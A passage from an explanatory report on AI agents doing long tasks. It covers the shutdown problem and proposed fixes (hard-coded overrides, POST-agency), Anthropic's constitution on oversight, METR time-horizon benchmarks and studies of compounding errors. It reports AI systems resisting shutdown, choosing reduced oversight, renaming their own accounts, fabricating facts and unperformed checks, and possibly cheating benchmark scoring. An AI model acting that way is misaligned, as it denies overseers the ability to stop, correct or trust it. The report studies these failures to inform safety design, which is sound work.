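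In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. Only the human knows which value applies. The agent's reward model is correct nine times in ten, but otherwise it contains a sign error that leads the agent to calculate that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. When the human orders a shutdown, the agent treats the order as evidence about the human's preferences. But an agent with the faulty model carries on, because it calculates that the risky action is better than shutting down under either preference.

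In 5% of cases, the model is faulty and the true value is −50, which lowers the human's average value by 2.5. Since no other case brings more than 2, the agent is not worth using whatever instructions the human gives. Carey then adds a hard-coded override that forces the agent to shut down on command regardless of its beliefs. The human can then order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does something else. This yields a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the other 10%, or 0.9 on average.

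The override does not prevent the loss if the agent can find a route that avoids the point where the override applies. Still, Carey's comparison supports putting important limits in the harness. A shutdown mechanism is for cases where other safeguards have failed, and one small module is easier to verify than everything an agent believes about human preferences.

### Patience and the off switch

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents in general. The first states that, under some mild-looking conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The second implies that useful agents will usually have one of these preferences. For example, an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer might discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a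 short run or a long one. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, it can lack a preference between the two runs in at most six.

Thornley's third theorem matters most for long tasks. It shows that, under certain conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence its own shutdown. Patience here means the willingness to give up something now for more later. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up today's 50 to avoid being shut down before tomorrow. An impatient agent would be safer in this respect but poorly suited to a week-long task, which may require a day of preparation before the agent produces anything useful.

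In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes what follows from the first theorem. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, yet drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is a warning that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about human wishes will not be indifferent to defying it. Thornley's conditions leave out these effects of the request, so Thorstad concludes that they don't show that a useful agent would resist a clear request to avert a catastrophe.

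This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about the long stretches of a run when nobody has asked for anything. Before any request gives it a reason to hold back, an agent could make itself harder to stop, for instance by starting processes that continue without it. The natural response is to train agents to avoid this, but Thornley doubts anyone could be confident that the learned aversion was general and strong enough.

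### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Thornley's theorems about useful agents assume complete preferences, meaning that when an agent has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one creates a preference. People often violate this assumption. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random when the mint has chocolate chips, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

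Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have the same kind of gap in their preferences between trajectories of different lengths. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". Such an agent prefers a good ten-hour run to a bad ten-hour run, but has no preference between a ten-hour run and a two-hour run, however good or bad either is. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it will be shut down. It then has no reason to resist shutdown, because resisting would use up resources that could serve its goal within a run of any given length.

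The agent can still plan ahead. Suppose one option adds $1 to the user's account now and nothing later, while another adds nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The agent gives equal weight to stopping early and running longer, so it compares 1 + 1 with 0 + 3 and chooses the second option. But because it ignores the actual chance of an early stop, it would make the same choice even if a stop were almost certain, which could leave more work unfinished than necessary.

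Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the idea in small grid worlds where agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The training reduces the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. Under one standard training method, agents with this reduced reward collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen run length, compared with 67% for ordinary agents. They also varied the run length, while ordinary agents always chose the same one. A small language model given similar choices as text picked the longer run 436 times in 1,000 and the shorter run the rest of the time, always taking the better coin for that length.

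A further test, with less encouraging results, used 100 prompts in which the model could get a higher expected reward by accepting less human oversight. An ordinary model chose that option 91% of the time and the retrained one 47%, but a fully neutral agent of the kind Thornley describes should never choose it. Cullen and colleagues note that some frontier models have resisted shutdown in artificial settings, though Thorstad considers such evidence too limited to support predictions of catastrophe.

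Thorstad also objects that an agent that is neutral about length keeps choosing at random between short and long runs, even when the long run would accomplish vastly more. Thornley expects this to be less of a problem in the wider world, because an agent's actions there seldom determine a run's length with certainty, and a neutral agent takes the chances of each length as given. Nobody has yet shown this with an agent doing real work.

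Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest making shutdown an AI's only final goal, so that it does useful work in order to be turned off. They argue that designers can deal with the obvious danger that it will manipulate people into shutting it down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats Hadfield-Menell's uncertainty and Thornley's preference gaps as complementary, and models the shutdown problem as a game in which the agent tries to satisfy human preferences.

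### Stopping in the middle of a long task

The off-switch game assumes that stopping has a value of zero and takes no time, but stopping halfway through a long task may cause harm and take a while. Soares and colleagues ask what shutting down would mean for an agent that has begun constructing a building. Halting every machine at once could endanger people nearby, whereas taking down what it has built would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. Similarly, immediately stopping an agent that is moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in the old database, some in the new one and a few in both.

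Suppose that having to clean up after a halt reduces the payoff by 5. In the earlier example, the value of deferring to the perfect overseer falls from 8 to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and the value of deferring to the overseer who refuses one request in ten at random falls from 1.8 to 1.3. A principal can reduce this loss by defining in advance where a job can safely stop, for example after each batch of records, and by having the agent finish the current batch before it halts unless continuing is the danger.

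Waiting for an answer also delays the work. If each delay loses an amount of value *w*, deferring to the perfect overseer (with no clearing up) is better than acting alone only when *w* is below 6. On trivial decisions, an agent that asks about everything will lose more from the delay than it gains from the answer. But if it never asks, its mistakes go uncorrected, and it will repeat a systematic one every time the same situation arises. An agent that defers completely can repeat the overseer's mistakes in the same way. If the overseer wrongly believes that a set of files is obsolete, they will approve every deletion, and the agent will carry them all out even if it has seen evidence that the files are in use. The agent should report that evidence with its request, so that the decision draws on what both of them know.

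The conflict is much smaller if the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. It can work on parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, or continue on its best guess, as long as it holds off on the action it asked about and can undo everything it does in the meantime. Suppose an answer takes five hours and the agent's guess is right 80% of the time. Stopping wastes five hours, while continuing wastes an average of one hour because the guess is wrong one time in five. If undoing the work after a wrong guess takes another *R* hours, continuing still wastes less time on average when 0.2 × (5 + *R*) is less than 5, so *R* must be less than 20 hours.

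That arithmetic no longer holds if questions accumulate. If five independent guesses are each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only about one in three, and later work may depend on all of them. Working ahead also puts pressure on the reviewer, who may approve a doubtful choice because rejecting it would waste a day's work. Capping the number of open questions would limit both problems. An agent ordered to stop, however, should not keep working as though the order were another open question.

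### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that sets out the values and priorities it wants its Claude models to have. According to Fortune (2026), the constitution puts broad safety first so that humans can oversee AI during a critical phase of development.

Anthropic argues that because training is unreliable, a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it, so people need to be able to notice and correct them. It therefore asks Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight, even when Claude is confident that its own judgment is better. Anthropic wants this priority to hold independently of Claude's other ethical reasoning, because a flaw in that reasoning could otherwise disable the safeguard against it. Carey similarly argues for an override that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, but Anthropic's safeguard is a trained disposition,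 which is much harder to verify than a small piece of code.

Anthropic allows Claude to disagree, object through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. Claude may not use deception or sabotage to get its way, or resist being stopped or retrained. Anthropic concedes that a model with good values would sometimes do better by ignoring its overseers, but accepts that loss because people cannot yet check a model's values well enough to know when to trust them.

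Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour improves. It regards giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. In November 2026, AI company leaders were still arguing over whether people should ever hand over such high-stakes decisions.

The constitution says that stopping for human input during long autonomous tasks can take a lot of time. It asks Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as finding a way to ask someone a question, or making its choices clear and reversible, while it continues with useful work. It also asks for special caution about destructive actions, since mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone, and says that pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. If an obstacle such as a refused permission blocks the task, Claude should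 report that it can't finish the task as specified instead of getting around a safeguard.

This fits the theory well, because the agent asks questions while continuing reversible work and pauses where the potential loss is largest. But it relies on the model to recognise which actions are destructive. The agent that renamed its own account in the simulated company apparently saw nothing to ask about, and an instruction to pause before risky steps would have helped only if it had recognised the step as risky.

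### Too little deference, or too much

Some critics want stronger obedience than Anthropic asks for. They argue that a model trained to care about the long-term good could conclude that it should evade human control to serve that good, whereas a model that cares only about following its current instructions has no such reason. They associate the simpler approach with OpenAI, whose Model Spec is the counterpart of Anthropic's constitution. They also worry that permission to refuse unethical orders could generalize in training, making the model less willing to accept correction of any kind. The concern is greater for long runs, because a model that holds its goals firmly enough to resist drift may also be slower to accept new ones.

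Anthropic answers that a model trained only to conform would have no other values to fall back on if its obedience failed, and that an obedient model is only as good as the person commanding it. Both arguments support giving a model its own values, but they don't show that those values will stay compatible with deference under pressure. Anthropic has to rely on training to keep them compatible.

Other critics object to deference itself. Thorstad's complaint about performance applies to any safety measure that makes an agent give up useful work to guard against a danger nobody has established. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue on moral grounds that if people create an AI with interests comparable to a human's, they should not design it to be servile or to undervalue its own interests. Thornley also acknowledges ethical issues with shutting down agents that serve people's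 old wishes and replacing them with agents that serve the new ones.

The weight of the moral objection depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, which Anthropic treats as an open question. The objection applies most directly to retraining and permanent shutdown. A coding agent loses very little if it is asked to wait for an answer before deleting a database, even if it has such interests.

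## Benchmarks: how success changes with task length

The formulas for approval gates and review intervals depend on how often an agent goes wrong. Benchmarks are the obvious way to measure this, because they give agents the same tasks repeatedly and count the failures. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to relate those failures to task length.

### How METR builds a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times, so it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

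As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each model then attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time. A program scores the results, and human reviewers look at runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to all the successes and failures. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, the curve is

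log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where α reflects the model's ability and β determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In METR's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (cited in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). On the curve through those two points, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. A task of four and a half hours, about twice the 50% horizon, therefore has a predicted success rate of 36%.

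An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A principal who reruns the agent after a failure will benefit only on the mixed third.

### From an hour to a working week

A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the 50% horizon measure in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These figures are now out of date. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind them took people eight hours or less. As models improved, fewer tasks remained that they could fail. In January 2026 METR released a revised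 suite with 228 tasks, up from 170, including more long ones.

The revision helped only temporarily. In a note that month on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because very long tasks are scarce and the times given for how long they take humans are more often guesses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

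On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

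The update also tested judgment, and models did worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, works best when a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

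This complicates the decision about how much discretion to give an agent. Deciding whether a shortcut is acceptable, or whether a doubt is worth interrupting someone for, also takes judgment, and the agent rarely gets quick, clear feedback on those decisions.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

Few employers would leave a worker alone with a job that the worker fails half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and they are far shorter. GPT-5's was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 14 to 1. (METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, and Cotra's 12 hours is the later figure.)

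Records of real work suggest that the gap was still wide in late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives data on its own researchers' use of agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Yet in September they succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes, judging by ratios that Naam (2026) calculated from the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The two figures may not cover exactly the same models and months, but only a large difference in timing could account for a gap that wide.

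### A half-life, and then a falling hazard

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that success falls with task length because an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it hasn't yet failed, it is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The agent's 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, is then a half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5 to the power *t*/*T*₅₀. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would therefore have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The hazard rate would be constant if a task consisted of many steps that all had to succeed, and the agent rarely recovered from a mistake.

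If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*).

Here λ sets the timescale, and *k* determines how the hazard changes with length. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1 and falls if it is below. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, with values clustered around 0.6. Newer models had a lower hazard at every length but about the same *k*. For people, *k* was about 0.37.

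In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton was probably right. Ord was persuaded because every model's *k* was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. GPT-5's two horizons also suggest a *k* below 1, because their ratio of 0.18 is much closer to the 0.15 implied by a *k* of 0.6 than to the 0.32 implied by a *k* of 1.

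The choice of curve matters little near 50% and a great deal at the reliability most delegated work requires. For a success rate *p*, the horizon is

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × (ln *p* / ln 0.5)^(1/*k*).

For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly the working week in METR's latest update, the formula gives these lengths:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
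|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

So a model that completes half of all week-long tasks might be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person two minutes or less. On very long tasks, a falling hazard implies a higher success rate than a constant one. The same model would have a 35% chance of completing an 80-hour task, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

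Neither figure in the bottom row is very reliable. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, according to Hamilton's comparison, and it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are very uncertain. METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The human value of *k* gives another reason for doubt. With *k* at 0.37, the formula implies that a person with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks lasting about a second and a half, which is absurd for a competent professional. METR has said that its human testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and such failures would lower the success rate on short tasks as well as long ones. A principal who needs 99% reliability on a particular short job will have to test the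 agent on it many times, and can't rely on a curve fitted mostly to harder work.

### Does an agent get safer as it goes on?

METR's data record whether an agent completed a task, not when it went wrong. The estimated hazard at hour ten comes from comparing success on tasks of different lengths, so a falling hazard may reflect differences among the tasks. It doesn't establish that an agent becomes more reliable as it works, so it doesn't justify a principal watching the first hours closely and relaxing afterwards.

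If half the tasks in a suite carry a constant 1% chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 20%, the average hazard starts at 10.5%. After ten hours, about 90% of the attempts at the easier tasks are still going, but only 11% of the attempts at the harder ones, so the average hazard among the survivors is 3%. After 20 hours it is 1.3%. The average falls because most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed, even though the agent has not improved. Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote to the original half-life paper.

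METR's repeated runs show that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at how often a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. This would happen in about 60% of sets of attempts if the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, but it happened in 83%. A mixture of easier and harder tasks could therefore account for at least part of the falling hazard, although the data can't show how much.

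The two explanations have very different implications for restarts. Harnesses often restart agents, for instance by clearing a full context window and handing a note to a fresh copy. Suppose the hazard falls because the agent becomes familiar with the job, and each restart returns the hazard to its high early rate. Under the *k* = 0.6 curve, the agent with the 40-hour horizon has a 7.3% chance of failing in its first hour of work and about a 1% chance in its fortieth. Without restarts, it completes a 40-hour task half the time. With one restart halfway through, it succeeds 40% of the time. If restarts divide the task into five equal parts, it succeeds 27% of the time, and with 40 one-hour parts, 5%.

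If the hazard falls only because some tasks are easier than others, restarting with a new copy does not make failure more likely, because an easy task remains easy for the next copy. The fall may also come partly from what the agent learns during the task, and a good handover note would keep some of that. Still, dividing a long job into short pieces is not necessarily safer.

If each part is tested before the next begins, the test catches every failure, and each new attempt is independent of the last, the 40 one-hour parts need only about 43 attempts in total. The attempts are probably not independent, though, for the same reason that repeated runs so often all succeed or all fail. An agent that has failed a part once may well fail it every time, and after two or three failures the principal learns more by looking at the part than by running another attempt.

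### How far to trust the human times

Time horizons depend on how long tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models succeeded at it, then compared difficulty with human time. The two were closely related overall, but difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

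For the strongest models, the new estimates nearly match METR's, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. The flat region matters more for reliability. The two 99% horizons in the example above, 2 minutes and 35 minutes, lie at its edges. If length barely predicts difficulty between them, a rule such as "let the agent work alone on anything under half an hour" would cover tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The suite's longest tasks took about 30 hours, and the relationship may not hold for longer ones.

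The human completion times are uncertain. METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, and it normally leaves failed human attempts out of the average. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through the calculation. Including the failed attempts, which suggest that tasks take longer than the successful attempts indicate, raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

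The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all the models alike doesn't change their rate of improvement. An error that grows with task length could distort the trend. This could happen if, for example, METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that. On this evidence, horizons are a much better guide to how fast models are improving than to what a given model can do in a given number of hours.

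### What the score leaves out

Even an exact time horizon would measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. An agent could work through a thousand separate one-hour problems over several days, and METR would still count each as a one-hour task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent does 40 hours of human work in five hours, it fails eight times as often per running hour as per hour of human work. The review-interval formula should use the hazard per running hour.

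METR's tasks are also more self-contained and better specified than most jobs, and nearly all come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or outside contractor could finish in two hours, and a colleague who knows the project may need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

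Naam argues that this makes the benchmark seriously misleading. For September 2026, Naam compares the 12 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times as long. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours. It was extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Real projects may also include jobs that nobody could complete, which a benchmark designer would try to remove. Comparing the same models reduces the ratio to 33, which is still large. The type of work also matters. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model).

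Other evidence from real work at least points in the same direction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from daily work at the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

Benchmark scores don't measure how much harm a failure causes, which is their most serious omission for deciding how much discretion to give an agent. A failed run lowers the score, and someone discards the environment. An agent that gives up without doing any damage gets the same zero as one that wipes a disk, and an agent that completes the task may get full marks even if it changed something it shouldn't have along the way. The rule for approval gates requires the chance of a harmful action, so the failure rate can't be used in its place.

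Suppose two jobs would each take a person 40 hours and cost $4,000 in wages, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing either. Running the agent and checking its work costs $500. If the job is to draft a new program that nobody will use until it passes inspection, delegating it has an expected gain of 0.5 × $4,000 − $500 = $1,500. If the job is to reorganise a live customer database, and a failed attempt does $100,000 of damage, delegating it has an expected loss of $48,500. The 50% horizon therefore does not work as a threshold for permission. It would stop an agent with a 30-hour horizon from writing the draft, even though delegating that job would still be worthwhile, and it would be far too lax for the database at any horizon agents are likely to reach soon. Tasks are not safer just because they are short, since deleting that database takes a person less than a minute, which is well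 within the horizon of every current model.

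## Step-by-step studies: how errors build up within a run

Benchmarks show whether a run succeeded, but to schedule reviews, a principal also needs to know when runs go wrong and how often agents correct their own mistakes. Several research groups have studied both questions, some by labelling every step of a run and others by planting errors and measuring their effects.

### The simplest model

The simplest model assumes independent steps with a constant hazard rate and treats any error as fatal, so an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability *p* to the power *n*. Setting that equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives

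*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

If errors are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. If the principal wants an 80% chance of success, the lengths fall to 22 and 223 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy per step can therefore greatly extend the length of task that is feasible. A gain from 99% to 99.9% would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. This sensitivity also makes the formula hard to use, because a principal who knows only that accuracy lies somewhere in that range could expect anywhere from 69 to 693 correct steps. Experiments also contradict the formula's assumption that accuracy stays constant.

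### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so only execution could go wrong. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers marked each turn on whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so they didn't count the same mistake twice.

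All but the smallest models had near 100% accuracy on the first turn, but accuracy fell as the run went on. Within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, was less than 50% likely to have made no errors. If its accuracy per turn had been constant, it would have had to be about 95.5% or lower from the first turn to produce that result.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Some models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, so length mattered. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Because they planted the errors themselves, differences in difficulty between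 runs can't explain the result.

Larger models were better at handling long runs but not at handling earlier mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models answering without step-by-step reasoning, were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns but still got worse as the researchers added mistakes to the history. Reasoning before answering largely prevented this in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. When reasoning, they worked through each new turn without referring to earlier answers.

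Other remedies were less effective. Removing old turns from the context helped models that didn't reason, but this works only when the old turns no longer matter. Asking models to recheck their previous answers helped some of them until the checking filled up the context window.

Most current agents reason before they act, so the effect may be much weaker now. But the running total is an easy test, because a model can ignore everything before the latest total. An agent on a real project has to build on files it edited and conclusions it noted hours earlier. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

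No direct replication on 2026 models appears to exist, but two papers from that year report related effects. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's earlier answers steer its later ones, and finds that removing a single direction from a model's internal representations eliminates the effect in all 22 models tested. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that agents built on small models become more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, and even more likely after it fails again. The effect is stronger when the error message quotes the failed call, so a harness could reduce it by describing the error instead.

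### Making the same task longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. It measures a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't count. The researchers extended operating-system and database tasks by inserting further necessary steps, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. For web and robot-arm tasks, they joined several separate jobs into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on these tasks.

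In most areas, success held up or declined gently as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very little lengthening on web tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks. Robot tasks got much harder at the first extension. GPT-5-mini's success rate on them fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If the second level had contained two jobs, each as easy as the first level, the simple model would have predicted 86% for GPT-5-mini instead of the observed 41%.

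The robot results don't show errors building up step by step. The agent wrote its entire plan in advance and a simulator carried it out, so the agent had no chance to see and correct a mistake. Each percentage also seems to come from only 27 attempts, a small sample. For the web and operating-system tasks, the researchers started with jobs that GPT-5-mini had solved every time. That selection inflates the starting success rate, so some of the later decline would probably have appeared even if the tasks had not been made longer.

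HORIZON still gives a reason not to set one step limit for every kind of work. A limit that suits a database agent could be far too generous for the same model on the web. Its creators also used an AI judge to classify the failures, and they report that planning errors and lost or forgotten information become more prominent as tasks lengthen. (Experiments on forgotten instructions test part of that claim directly.)

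### What happens after a mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied errors in 2,518 runs of more realistic work in software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and biological data analysis. In the software runs, the agent got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the computer-use runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

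These ratios, roughly 11 to 14, are far from what we would see if errors were independent, as the simple model assumes. Some runs being harder than others could explain part of the pattern, as it could for the clustered incidents that Yan and colleagues found. The planted-error experiment is better evidence that errors cause later errors, but it used a much simpler task.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake seems to depend heavily on its environment. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases and still completed the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong but completed only 19% of such tasks. Rahman and colleagues call these recovery figures directional because they come from smaller samples. If the pattern holds, an agent can have more discretion where good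 tests check its work, even if it is poor at noticing its own errors.

### Where the fatal error enters

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the source of the renamed-account example, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents share the work. They used Claude to read each run in full and record the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, that fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run.

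In 42% of the original faults, an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent fabricated something, either asserting a fact it had never observed or reporting a check it had never made. Errors then tended to pass from one agent's beliefs into its messages and from there into another agent's actions.

Human annotators found a similar pattern in coding agents. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) examines 1,184 failed runs by seven models, most of them from 2025. The median run lasted 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. In one run, an agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place, and nothing revealed the problem until the agent tried to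 save the work to the project's version history at step 23.

The errors look early partly because recording the earliest relevant fault in each run lowers the median position. If every run had two independent faults at random points, the earlier one would have a median position of 29%. This effect can't explain the whole result, because Wang and colleagues found a second independent fault in only a minority of runs. A failed run may also continue long after its outcome is settled, which makes the error look early as a percentage of the run. The renamed-account run, for example, spent its last 81 turns waiting.

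The runs were also short, with a median length in the larger collection of about 33 steps for one system and 9 for the other. An error 18% of the way through comes at about step 6 in a 33-step run but at step 540 in a 3,000-step run. None of these studies establishes whether very long runs go wrong the same percentage of the way through, at the same early step, or at a new point each time the agent begins another part of the job.

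### Contrary evidence that agents ignored

In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), Wang and colleagues found that the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure appeared. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the agents had this evidence but did not act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

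An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents made some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but no response removed the error and only four removed part of it. A typical new plan changed the next action while keeping the false belief behind it, so the agent fell into the same loop in a different form. (For the same reason, restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only a minority of runs.)

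These figures come only from failed runs, so they can't be used to measure how often agents recover from errors. If an agent had acted on the contrary evidence and removed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and never entered the sample. It is therefore unsurprising that no response in the sample worked.

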